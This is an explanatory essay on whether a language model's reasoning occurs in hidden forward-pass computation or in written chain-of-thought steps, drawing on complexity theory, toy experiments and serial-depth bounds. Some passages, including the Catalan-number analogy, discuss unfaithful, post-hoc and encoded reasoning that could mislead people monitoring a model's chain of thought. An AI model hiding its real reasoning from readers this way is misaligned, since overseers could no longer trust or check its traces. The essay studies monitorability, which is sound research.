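# Where a language model's reasoning happens: computation inside the forward pass and computation in written steps

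## What does it mean for a step to happen inside the model or in its written reasoning?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a numeral or a punctuation mark. When a user asks a question, the model can answer immediately or first write out its working, which researchers call a chain of thought (CoT). Chains of thought started as a prompting technique, after people found that models solved more problems when prompted to work step by step. Developers now also train "reasoning models" to write chains of thought, often very long ones, before answering.

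A language model does a great deal of computing between one token and the next, and none of it appears in the text. The written steps look like a record of how the model reached its answer, and they may well have helped it get there, but any particular step in solving the problem could have taken place either in the numbers inside the network or by way of the text. People who measure what language models can do need to know which, and so do people who hope to catch a model misbehaving by reading its reasoning.

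We will use one example throughout: "Which element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Answering takes two lookups, or hops. The number 86 links them but doesn't appear in the question, and researchers call such a link the bridge entity. The question is slightly reworded from Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, which tests how many hops current models can manage when they must answer immediately.

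### How information moves through the model

Before the network runs, a tokeniser splits the question into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each number into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each layer outputs one vector per token position, called the hidden state at that position. The layer's attention part lets each position draw on the vectors at earlier positions, giving more weight to the relevant ones, so the vector at "died" can come to reflect that the person who died is Tesla. Its feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it ends by scoring every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token.

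A decoding rule picks the next token, either by taking the one with the highest score or by sampling, which means drawing at random with odds that follow the scores. The chosen token joins the end of the sequence, and the next forward pass begins. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) divides this process into tokenising, forward computation, selecting, appending and rendering. Later passes work from the history of tokens, and the characters on the user's screen are only a rendering of it. Boman uses this point to correct the common picture of a model reading its own notes.

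What matters most for the present question is the direction in which information can travel. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, write the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, as a pair of equations (leaving aside some normalisation and shortcut connections):

$$z_t^l = \mathrm{Attn}(x_t^l, \{x_{t-\tau}^l, \ldots, x_{t-1}^l\}), \qquad x_t^{l+1} = \mathrm{FF}(z_t^l)$$

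Here $x_t^l$ is the vector that enters layer $l$ at position $t$, and $\tau$ is how far back attention reaches. The output, $x_t^{l+1}$, is one layer above all of its inputs. No term lets layer 3 at a later position read what layer 30 produced at an earlier one, even though the model has already computed it. Information can move to later positions and higher layers but not to lower layers, so in a model with $L$ layers it takes at most $L$ steps within a pass, as *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) puts it. A longer input adds computation within each layer but does not raise this limit.

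A result computed in the top layers can reach the bottom layers only through a sampled token, which the model writes and then takes in at the bottom on the next pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) discuss this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper on reading chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Their central argument is that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the text somewhere.

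A written token carries little information to the next step. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess models that reason without written steps, describes the hidden vector collapsing into one discrete word, which the model must then re-read as ordinary text. A hidden state may hold thousands of numbers, whereas a choice among 100,000 tokens conveys fewer than 17 bits. If the model's scores were split between "86" and "87", the sampled token would not show the split. The upper layers at later positions can still attend to the hidden states that show it, but the lower layers have only the token.

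Fan and colleagues measured the effect of the restriction by removing it. Their Feedback Transformer gives every layer access to a blend of all the layers at earlier positions. In one test, the model had to follow 100 random moves and turns on a small grid and give the final position. The standard transformer reached 68% accuracy and the modified one 100%. In another, the model had to execute 100 simple program statements on three variables. The standard transformer scored 33.7% and the modified one 99.1%, and doubling the standard model's layers from four to eight raised its score only to 47.4%. These results confirm that the restriction hurts performance when a quantity needs constant updating, but they come from small networks on toy tasks and don't show how much it limits a model with far more layers on a two-hop question.

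### Four routes to radon

A model might have seen the Tesla question and its answer in training and recall "radon", in which case nothing in the network represents 86. Other shortcuts are harder to spot. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues ask models to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have encountered Johansson and the United States in the same training texts, or may guess the United States because it is so often the answer. Either way, it answers correctly without using the year 1984. Familiar phrases can also let a model skip a hop. Greenblatt tried to keep expressions like "17th US president" out of his tests, because a model can resolve that one to Andrew Johnson almost as directly as it would read a name.

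Alternatively, the network performs both lookups before it outputs anything. The hidden state at the end of the question represents 86 by some middle layer, higher layers use it to find the element, and "radon" is the first token the model writes. If the age emerges only near the top layer, too few layers remain to find the element. To test whether models can do this without having stored the answer, Balesni and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models on invented facts, which no earlier text could have combined. The models, among them Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, failed to chain two invented facts but could chain an invented fact with a real one. So models can combine facts inside the network, though evidently not every pair they know.

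The same two lookups can also be spread across filler tokens, which carry no information about the problem. Greenblatt placed a count from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer, and the strongest models did better with it. Each filler token adds a position with its own hidden states, so one position might settle Tesla's age at death in a middle layer, and a later position might use that result in a higher layer to find the element. But filler can't carry the 86 back to the first layer. Even if the model writes the filler itself, over hundreds of passes, the tokens would be the same whatever Tesla's age had been, so none of them can carry it. Filler therefore allows more computation, but the number of layers still limits the longest chain of dependent steps.

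Finally, the model can write "86". The pass that produces this token needs only the first lookup. The next pass takes the token in at the bottom layer and can use the whole stack for the second. Writing the step is helpful but not essential for a two-hop question, while problems with long enough chains can require it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved, under standard conjectures, that enough written steps let a transformer recognise patterns that it could not recognise without them. The token also stays in the context, so the model can use it again if the user next asks for the element after radon. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), a study of language-model agents, distinguishes between using written reasoning to compute something and using it as a note to consult later.

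### Steps, rather than answers

The routes differ in how 86 gets from the first lookup to the second. In embedded computation, the model carries out steps in its hidden states, and the results reach the answer without being written as tokens. In offloaded computation, the model writes the results of steps as tokens, which later forward passes read and depend on. This dependence is essential. If a model writes "86" but gets to radon from a hidden representation of 86 that it had already formed, the step was embedded, because the model did not use the written number.

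A model can quite easily work out a result before writing it. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* points out that training shapes each forward pass to help with all later tokens, not only the next one. While a model writes "Tesla died at the age of", most of those words are easy to predict, so the passes that produce them have spare capacity. During those passes, the model may work out 86, or radon, the element with that atomic number, before it writes the age.

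Offloading a step never eliminates embedded steps, because a forward pass produces every written token. For example, Tesla was born in July 1856 and died in January 1943. A model that immediately writes "86" as his age at death has either recalled the age or done the subtraction internally. A model that writes both dates and then "86" has offloaded the dates, but it still does the subtraction internally, including the correction for his dying before his birthday that year. Without that correction, it would get 87. The model could write out the correction too, but smaller steps would remain internal. *Galactica* (2022), which introduced a language model for science, similarly observes that written working generally gives the main steps and leaves out the lower-level ones between them.

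Whether the model reasoned internally or in writing is therefore a question about each step, such as the subtraction or the lookup of element 86, and has no single answer for a whole response. Wang (2026) nonetheless proposes a general answer in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*. Wang distinguishes the content of the visible text, the path of the hidden states, and the amount of serial computation, and argues that researchers should study the hidden path by default. Wang offers this as a working hypothesis, concedes that few experiments hold the amount of computation fixed, and makes an exception for systems that force the answer to depend on the text. The distinction is useful because a model that does better on Tesla-like questions when it writes first may benefit from the token "86" or from the extra positions, and accuracy alone can't be used to tell which. But the general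 answer is less helpful for a particular step. All of a model's reasoning is latent in one sense, since hidden states produce every token, but this doesn't settle whether this model needed its written "86" to answer this question.

### What the model could do, what it did, and what its text says

Much confusion comes from treating three questions about a step as one: whether the model could have carried it out without writing, whether it did so on this run, and what happened according to its text.

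To find out what a model could do, one puts it in a no-CoT condition, where it must answer without writing any reasoning first. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turn the comparison into a number they call Necessity. Let $p_{\mathrm{Orig}}$ be the probability of the model's answer given its chain of thought, and $p_{\mathrm{Nec}}$ the probability of that same answer when the prompt tells the model not to think. Then

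$$\mathrm{Nec} = \frac{\log p_{\mathrm{Orig}} - \log p_{\mathrm{Nec}}}{-(\log p_{\mathrm{Orig}} + \log p_{\mathrm{Nec}})}$$

Necessity is about 0.84 if "radon" has probability 0.9 with the reasoning and 0.3 without it, and zero if the two probabilities are equal. Liu and colleagues use values near zero to detect reasoning written after the fact. But a zero shows only that the model was equally likely to answer "radon" without the reasoning. When it did write "86", it may still have used that number to reach its answer, just as someone who can add in their head may use a pencil.

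What the model did on a given run is a causal question, so answering it requires an intervention. We could change the written "86" to "79", the atomic number of gold, and see whether the answer becomes gold, or we could change the hidden states and leave the text alone.

A model's written reasoning may not describe how the model reached its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) stresses that a trace can help a model reach a correct answer even if it misrepresents how the model got there and isn't a valid derivation. For example, "Tesla died at 87, and element 87 is radon" reaches the correct answer, radon, despite two errors, since Tesla died at 86 and radon is element 86. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), which compares nine open-weight models on seven benchmarks, finds that hidden states often commit to an answer at a different point from when the text arrives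 at it.

Korbak and colleagues make a related distinction between the necessity and the propensity to think out loud. Models can't do some tasks without writing out their reasoning, and on others they write it out although they don't need to. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak argues that the case for unfaithful reasoning is sometimes overstated because researchers concentrate on tasks where the model doesn't need the text, so its written reasoning can be just for show. This is a fair criticism of anyone who generalises from easy questions to hard ones, but it doesn't show that written reasoning is faithful on hard questions. When a model needs to write to solve a task, some information must pass through the text, but other relevant reasoning may stay out of it, as Korbak and colleagues themselves say.

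### Reasoning text as saved state

How can text help a model to its answer and yet fail to explain it? Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, reply with an analogy. Someone is in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds their memory resets to what it was when they came in, and in each interval they can read the board and add one word. They would jot down intermediate results. They would often do several sums mentally before writing one figure, and they might use abbreviations that mean nothing to anyone else. The person is the model and the interval is a forward pass. In symbols, $S_0$ is the user's input and

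$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model and $\oplus$ appends its new token to the sequence. Only the sequence passes from one cycle to the next, so Levy and colleagues regard it as the state of a computation. A state has to contain what the next step needs. It has no duty to describe the last one.

Real systems keep data from earlier positions in a key-value cache, but only to save time, since the model could recompute all of it from the tokens. Either way, upper layers can attend to earlier results, which is how a hidden 86 survives a stretch of filler. The analogy can mislead here because it suggests that mental work is lost at every reset. The tokens determine everything the model has to work with, but the model can use results that aren't written in them.

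Levy and colleagues illustrate the difference between state and explanation with the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, ...), each of which a program can compute from those before it. A program that appends each number to a list and reads the list back needs the 14 to compute the 42, yet few would call the list an explanation of 42. Another program might compute two numbers per cycle and write only the second, which leaves the list incomplete. A third might add ten to each number when writing it and subtract ten when reading it, so that the list runs 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. This program works just as well, but its list misleads anyone who takes the numbers at face value. A language model that wrote "96" and read it back as 86 would be doing the same thing. The step would be fully offloaded to the text, but a human reader would misunderstand it. Liu and colleagues call this encoded reasoning.

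The argument shows that reasoning text could mean something different to the model than it does to us. Levy and colleagues say outright that the text is not a faithful explanation, but the analogy doesn't support that stronger claim. Korbak and colleagues expect models trained on human language to have a strong tendency to use words in their ordinary sense, so that people can understand the text by default. Levy and colleagues allow for something similar as a hypothesis. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a written "86" means 86 to the model.

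Researchers also disagree about which text counts as a chain of thought. Suppose a model finds the answer, radon, while processing the question, then writes two sentences about Tesla before giving it. Some researchers would say those sentences are not a chain of thought, because a chain of thought must help produce the answer. On this definition, a question answered at once has an empty chain of thought. Liu and colleagues still use the term for such sentences, but class the case as a pathology, post-hoc rationalisation. There is a good reason for the strict definition, since sentences that had no part in producing an answer are poor evidence of what led to it. But nobody can tell just by reading whether a passage meets the definition, so researchers would have to run an experiment before they knew what to call it. A single text may also mix text that helped with text that didn't, such as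 dates that later passes used and a closing remark that they ignored. It is more practical to call all the reasoning text before the final answer a chain of thought, and to ask whether anything later depended on each step.

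## Which problems need more sequential steps than one forward pass has?

A model's layers limit how many dependent steps it can carry out in one forward pass, but writing a token lets it start again from the bottom layer. Whether a model must write therefore depends on how long a chain of dependent steps the problem requires, which is called its serial depth. The obvious method may use a much longer chain than necessary. Adding 1,000 numbers one by one takes 999 additions in a row, but adding them in pairs, then repeatedly adding the resulting sums in pairs, takes only ten rounds. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or hardware they need, has tools for showing when such a shortcut probably doesn't exist.

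### Circuits as a model of the forward pass

A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, that turns input bits into an output. Its size is how many gates it has, and its depth is how many gates a signal passes through on the longest route from input to output. Gates at the same level can work simultaneously, so depth corresponds to time on a machine with unlimited parallel hardware. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists work with families that contain one circuit for every length $n$. In a uniform family, one program that uses little memory can print the circuit for any $n$. Without this condition, the circuits for different lengths may have nothing in common, and a family could solve problems that no algorithm can, because the answers could be built into its circuits.

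Five classes of problems matter here. The circuits in the first three have polynomial size, meaning at most $n^c$ gates for some fixed $c$.

| Class | What solves the problems in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth, whose AND and OR gates take any number of inputs | Adding two $n$-bit numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Counting, multiplying, sorting |
| NC1 | Circuits of depth proportional to $\log n$, whose gates take two inputs | Evaluating a logical formula |
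| L | An ordinary algorithm with working memory proportional to $\log n$ | Finding out whether two points in a network are connected |
| P | An ordinary algorithm that runs in polynomial time | Solving linear equations |

A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, so a circuit can count in a single level. Each class (in its uniform version) contains the one before it. Theorists have proved that AC0 is smaller than TC0, because no AC0 circuit family can compute parity (whether the number of ones in the input is odd). Most expect TC0 to be smaller than NC1 too, but nobody has proved that, or even that TC0 is smaller than P.

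Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that uniform TC0 circuits can reproduce anything a transformer computes in one forward pass, provided that the number of layers is fixed and that each number inside the model has at most $c \log n$ bits, where $n$ is now the number of input tokens. The proof goes through the model layer by layer. A function of $c \log n$ bits has only $2^{c \log n} = n^c$ possible inputs, so a circuit three levels deep can store the whole function as a lookup table and still have polynomial size. This takes care of the feed-forward part and of attention's comparisons between positions. Attention must also add up contributions from all $n$ positions, which threshold gates (majority gates with an adjustable cut-off) can do in some constant depth $d_\oplus$. A transformer with $d$ layers then needs a circuit of depth

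$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,d$$

and $n$ does not appear in the formula. A longer input makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

The argument works for any weights and any attention function, whereas earlier proofs assumed an idealised form of attention. It depends mainly on the limit on precision. A number with $\log n$ bits can index any position in the input, but one vector can't hold a lossless copy of a long input. Earlier work showing that transformers can perform any computation assumed infinite precision.

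Real models use 16 or 32 bits per number however long the input is, which for long enough inputs is a tighter limit than $c \log n$. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer with a constant number of bits, rounding after every addition, stays within AC0, so it can't compute the parity of a long enough string. They also found a gap in the earlier theory. Its proofs in effect add all the terms exactly and round once at the end, but when a machine rounds after each addition, the result depends on the order of the terms. Li and colleagues recovered the TC0 bound for fixed-point numbers of logarithmic precision but left it open for floating-point numbers, which real models use. Their circuit families are non-uniform.

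If TC0 is smaller than P, no single forward pass can solve linear equations of every size. The transformer's main practical advantage is that the work within a layer runs in parallel, which lets developers train it at enormous scale. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that this parallelism also causes the limit, and that any equally parallel design would probably have similar limits.

### Five objects and a list of swaps

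Suppose five boxes in a row contain an apple, a book, a cup, a die and an egg, or A B C D E for short. The instructions are to swap the contents of boxes 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 2 and 5. A model that writes the arrangement after each swap produces

$$\text{BACDE} \to \text{BCADE} \to \text{ECADB} \to \text{ECDAB} \to \text{EBDAC}$$

and can report that the apple is in box 4. To write each arrangement, it needs only the last one and the next instruction. Five objects have 120 arrangements and there are ten possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 entries covers every case. The table would be the same for a list of a million swaps.

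Without writing out steps, the model must get from the list of swaps to the final arrangement in one pass. It can combine the first two swaps into a single rearrangement while it combines the third and fourth, then keep combining the results in pairs, as with the 1,000 numbers. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and twenty for a million. The number of rounds grows in proportion to $\log n$ for $n$ swaps, which puts the problem in NC1. But the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough list will need more rounds than the model can perform in one pass.

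Some problems can be solved by a cleverer method whose depth doesn't grow at all. For example, if every instruction turned a dial by some number of notches, the order wouldn't matter, and a circuit could count how often each instruction occurs. The order of swaps does matter. Swapping boxes 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 turns ABC into BCA, while the reverse order gives CAB. But order can't be the whole explanation, because it also matters with three or four objects, and constant-depth threshold circuits can track those.

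A theorem that David Barrington proved in 1986 explains this by showing that rearrangements of five objects can carry out logic. Let the rearrangements $s$ and $t$ represent two statements, where a true statement moves the objects in a particular way and a false one leaves them in place. Suppose we perform $s$, then $t$, then undo $s$, then undo $t$. If either statement is false, the moves cancel and the objects end up where they began. If both are true, and the order of $s$ and $t$ matters, the objects end up in a different arrangement, so the sequence computes AND. NOT takes only one extra rearrangement, so nesting such sequences can evaluate any logical formula. Each level of nesting makes the list four times as long, so a formula $\log_2 n$ levels deep needs about $4^{\log_2 n} = n^2$ rearrangements, which is still polynomial.

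With three objects, the order of the rearrangements produced at the first level doesn't matter, so everything cancels at the second level. With four objects, everything cancels by the third level. Five is the smallest number for which the nesting can continue indefinitely without everything cancelling. By Barrington's theorem, any problem in NC1 can therefore be translated into a list of rearrangements of five objects, each of which takes at most four swaps. If constant-depth threshold circuits could follow every such list, they could solve every problem in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

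Li and colleagues combine this with the bound on forward passes to show that, if TC0 differs from NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed-point numbers of logarithmic precision can track five objects through lists of every length without writing intermediate steps. The bound and Barrington's theorem are both proved, but it is only conjectured that the two classes differ. If they are the same, a single pass might be able to track the objects.

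### How many written steps are enough

Written steps don't all add power equally, and a short chain of thought may add none. Merrill and Sabharwal, in their later paper on chains of thought, write $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ for the problems that a transformer can solve with $t(n)$ written steps on an input of length $n$, and prove that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n).$$

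The left side means that the transformer can do anything a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can do in $t(n)$ steps. The right side means that an ordinary algorithm using $t(n) + \log n$ memory can simulate the transformer. The algorithm needs to store only the written tokens, since it can recompute everything else from them.

Suppose first that the number of written steps grows with the logarithm of the input length, so that 1,000 input tokens allow about ten steps. The right-hand bound then places the transformer within L, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which so few steps would help. Li and colleagues prove a tighter result, again for fixed-point numbers and non-uniform circuits, that the transformer stays within TC0. If each written token is a 0 or a 1, ten tokens can form only 1,024 chains. A circuit can check all of them in parallel,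 find the one the model would have written, and output its answer. For $\log n$ tokens the number of chains is polynomial in $n$, so the circuit's size stays polynomial and its depth constant.

When the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a device with a fixed number of states that moves to a new state with each symbol it reads. The swap tracker is a finite-state machine with 120 states. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the last written token holds the current state, attention fetches the next input symbol, and the feed-forward part looks up the new state. Again assuming that TC0 is smaller than NC1, a transformer cannot simulate every such machine without written steps.

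If the number of written steps grows with the square of the input length, the transformer can decide whether someone can get from one web page to another by following links. With polynomially many steps, it can solve exactly the problems in P. Li and colleagues reach a similar result with a different construction, in which each written token records the output of one gate, so $T$ tokens can simulate a circuit with $T$ gates, whatever its depth.

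In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved by construction that transformers of constant size can solve two basic mathematical tasks by writing derivations in a common mathematical format. These derivations are closer than a record of gate outputs to the working that language models produce in practice.

Results about what a model can compute rest on more assumptions than results about what it can't. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions need attention that averages equally over the best-matching positions and ignores the current one, as well as a modified version of the usual normalisation step. Their upper bounds hold with or without these features. They also concede that a polynomial number of passes through a large model probably takes too much computation to be practical.

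### Passing on hidden vectors in place of tokens

Some models repeat computation without writing anything. A latent reasoning model feeds a hidden vector back to itself where an ordinary model would feed back a token. A looped transformer sends the hidden states at all positions through the same layers again. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) examines what each approach can do that written steps can't, and what written steps can do that each approach can't.

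A computation can be represented as a graph whose nodes are operations, with arrows from each result to the operations that use it. A chain of thought can go through the graph one node at a time, so the number of tokens grows with the number of nodes. A model that passes on hidden vectors can compute every node whose inputs are ready and carry all the results forward together, so the number of iterations grows only with the length of the longest path. For example, combining 1,000 swaps in pairs takes 999 operations but only ten rounds. This advantage requires vectors wide enough to hold all those results, so the proof lets the model's width grow polynomially with the size of the input.

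Xu and Sato compare latent reasoning with chain of thought using the classes TC$^k$, which consist of the problems that threshold circuits of depth proportional to $(\log n)^k$ can solve. With $(\log n)^k$ iterations, latent reasoning solves exactly the problems in TC$^k$. A chain of thought with $(\log n)^k$ tokens stays within TC$^{k-1}$, because the chain can be cut into $(\log n)^{k-1}$ blocks of $\log n$ tokens, and a constant-depth circuit that tries all possible chains can replace each block. For $k = 1$, about $\log n$ latent iterations are enough to track the five objects, but if TC$^0$ differs from NC$^1$, $\log n$ written tokens are not. For general $k$, the theorems separate the two methods only if TC$^{k-1}$ and TC$^k$ differ, which is unproved. The theorems cover deterministic models and allow a different model for each input length.

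Comparing models by number of iterations makes looped transformers look somewhat more efficient than they are, because each loop recomputes every position, while a model that writes out its steps can reuse stored values. Xu and Sato reply that the waiting time is comparable, because fetching the stored values leaves much of the hardware idle.

An ordinary transformer can make the same savings if it has enough layers. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, study a task in which the model finds the previous occurrence of a token, moves to the token that followed it, and repeats this $k$ times. They prove that a number of layers proportional to $\log k$ is necessary and sufficient for a transformer of reasonable size. The model can compute where the link at each position leads, then look up the result already computed at that destination.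 Repeating the lookup doubles the number of links covered each time, from one to two, four and eight. The model can start at every position at once because all the links are in the input, so the result may not carry over to questions like the Tesla one, where it has to recall each fact. Sanford and colleagues also prove that shallow transformers with a chain of thought lose the advantage of doubling.

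Logarithmic depth is also enough to find the connected parts of a graph. The evidence that fewer layers wouldn't be enough depends on another conjecture, which is that no fast parallel procedure can distinguish one large ring from two rings half the size.

In Xu and Sato's comparison, written steps have their own advantage, which comes from randomness. A model that samples its tokens can use those random choices to estimate how many solutions a problem has, such as the number of ways to colour a map, even where exact counting is intractable. A chain of thought can also sample from some probability distributions that latent reasoning can't represent. But the latent models in this comparison are deterministic, so the result shows the value of randomness more than that of writing, and it doesn't cover a latent model with random noise added to its vectors.

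### From the theorems to a trained model

These theorems don't determine whether a particular model can track ten swaps without writing out steps. They apply as the input grows without limit while the number of layers stays fixed, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that short instances may be easy. Ten swaps need only four rounds of pairing, and large models have dozens of layers. Finding the limit for such models requires numerical bounds, which the complexity classes don't provide.

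Experiments on small models show this limit. He and colleagues trained transformers to track the result of applying a list of rearrangements to five objects in order. They used the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, which mathematicians call $A_5$ and which are as hard for a constant-depth model as all 120. The models received the correct running result at every position during training, so a lack of feedback can't explain their failures. Without written steps, a two-layer model could follow about the first 8 rearrangements in a list, a four-layer model about 30, and an eight-layer model about 110. The eight-layer figure may be an underestimate because the longest lists had 128 rearrangements. Models that wrote down the running result were right every time at all lengths.

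Li and colleagues ran a similar test with all 120 rearrangements. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5 at random. They also trained models to predict the intermediate results without reading them back, but only the models with a chain of thought solved the task well. The benefit therefore came from feeding the results back in, not just from the extra training signal.

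Another difficulty is that a circuit can fail on some inputs and still get nearly all of them right. A proof that no single pass solves every instance is then compatible with a model that scores 99%. For $A_5$, He and colleagues close this loophole, on a slightly stronger form of the conjecture. Their method works for lists of any length, but three rearrangements $a$, $b$ and $c$ are enough to show it. Choose four random rearrangements $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and replace $a$ with $w^{-1} a x$, $b$ with $x^{-1} b y$ and $c$ with $y^{-1} c z$, where $w^{-1}$ is the rearrangement that undoes $w$. The random parts in the middle cancel:

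$$(w^{-1} a x)(x^{-1} b y)(y^{-1} c z) = w^{-1} (abc)\, z$$

The new list is completely random, but anyone who knows its result can remove $w^{-1}$ and $z$ to recover the original list's result. Enough repetitions of a circuit that beat guessing on random lists could therefore solve any list. So a single pass does essentially no better than chance on long enough random lists. Few tasks have such a proof. For the mathematics problems that developers use to test their models, nobody knows how much a single pass could achieve.

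A model's failure without written steps is also weaker evidence than it looks, because training may not find a method that exists. The limits apply to every setting of the weights, including those of trained models, but Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the constructions show only that suitable weights exist. One task from He et al., on a different collection of 60 elements, can be solved perfectly by a constant-depth circuit, yet their models without a chain of thought scored only 1/4 on lists of 128. The models had learned the part of the answer that counting can provide and were guessing among the four remaining possibilities.

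Another of their experiments has the same problem. They trained models to write only every second running result, or every third, and so on, and accuracy stayed at chance unless the models wrote every one. They conclude that a chain helps only when its length grows with the input, but a chain half as long as the input also grows with it. A model that can follow 30 rearrangements in one pass can easily combine two per step, so the more likely explanation is that training failed to find the method.

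The same caution applies to large models. He and colleagues put the $A_5$ problem into words for Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, using versions with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt described an object with 60 possible orientations, listed what each rotation does to each of them, and asked for the final orientation after 4 to 16 rotations. Without written reasoning, the models scored at most 3%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing. Something other than serial depth must have limited them, perhaps the long table in the prompt, even though the theory also predicts low scores on this problem. They did equally badly on a version that amounts to adding numbers on a 60-hour clock, which a single pass can do by counting, and four rotations are few enough for even the two-layer models trained for the task. With written reasoning, the largest model reached 62% on four rotations and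 29% on eight, but beyond eight no model exceeded 7.5%, although in principle one written step per rotation would have been enough.

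## How much sequential computation fits between two written tokens?

Layer count is only a rough way to compare how much sequential computation real models can do in one pass, because layers differ in what they contain and researchers have no agreed rule for whether a normalisation step is a separate layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts elementary operations instead.

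### Counting operations

They treat a neural network as a circuit whose wires carry numbers of fixed precision. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger, or it can apply a function to a single number. If the network has weights $\theta$ and computes the function $f_\theta$, its depth is

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

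where $C$ is any circuit that computes $f_\theta$ and $P$ is any path through it from an input to an output. Taking the minimum over circuits makes the depth independent of how programmers happened to write the network. The number of gates must be polynomial in the number of weights, because otherwise a gigantic table of every possible input and its answer could disguise a long computation as a lookup.

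Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of any stretch of computation between one point that a person can read and the next. In an ordinary transformer, the readable points are the prompt and every token the model writes, so each stretch is one forward pass. The last pass is the deepest because it processes the longest sequence. A 10,000-token sequence therefore has the same opaque serial depth whether it is mostly the user's question or mostly the model's own reasoning.

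Finding the shallowest equivalent circuit is probably intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues compute an upper bound on its depth. Their algorithm traces back from each readable point through the operations that feed into it until it reaches other readable points, then adds up the operations' depths along the longest route. An operation on many numbers counts as several rounds. For example, adding $n$ numbers in pairs contributes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ to the depth.

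They demonstrate the method on a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so the first layer has depth 2. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies four values by weights (1), adds the products in pairs (2) and applies a ReLU (1), for a depth of 4. The output neuron multiplies and adds in the same way but has no ReLU, so its depth is 3 and the network's total is 9. Neurons in the same layer work simultaneously, so widening a layer adds little depth. With 1,024 neurons per hidden layer instead of four, each sum would take ten rounds instead of two, and the total would rise only to 25.

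### The bounds for Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft the calculations and checked them by hand.

| Model | Layers | Longest input (tokens) | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 32,768 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 128,000 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 128,000 | 8,754 |
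| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 128,000 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep, because much of the extra size comes from wider layers.

A depth of 4,490 doesn't mean 4,490 steps of reasoning. In the 1B model, 22 of the 26 layers attend only to the most recent 512 tokens, and each adds 169 to the depth. Of the 169, 124 are rounds of adding numbers in pairs, mostly because matrix multiplications and normalisation steps sum over the 1,152 numbers in a hidden state. For the Tesla question, the model's 26 rounds of attention and feed-forward processing are a more informative count. Looking up his age at death may take several of these rounds.

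These figures are upper limits on how much sequential computation a model could do between two tokens. They depend only on the architecture, so a copy of Gemma 3 1B with random weights also gets 4,490, even though it can't answer anything. A trained model may also leave most of its depth unused, as Qwen3's failure to track even four rotations suggests. A high limit therefore doesn't show that a model reasons internally. A low limit would be more informative, because it would rule out long hidden computations whatever the weights.

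Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates a bound from a model's code in seconds. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are 27 to 29% above those calculated by hand because it misses some shortcuts. For a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of its weights for each token, they got a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that mixtures of experts are probably shallower than ordinary models of similar size. But the mixture model also had fewer layers than Gemma (28 rather than 48), and its bound was for a much shorter sequence (512 tokens rather than 128,000).

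### Deciding what counts as readable

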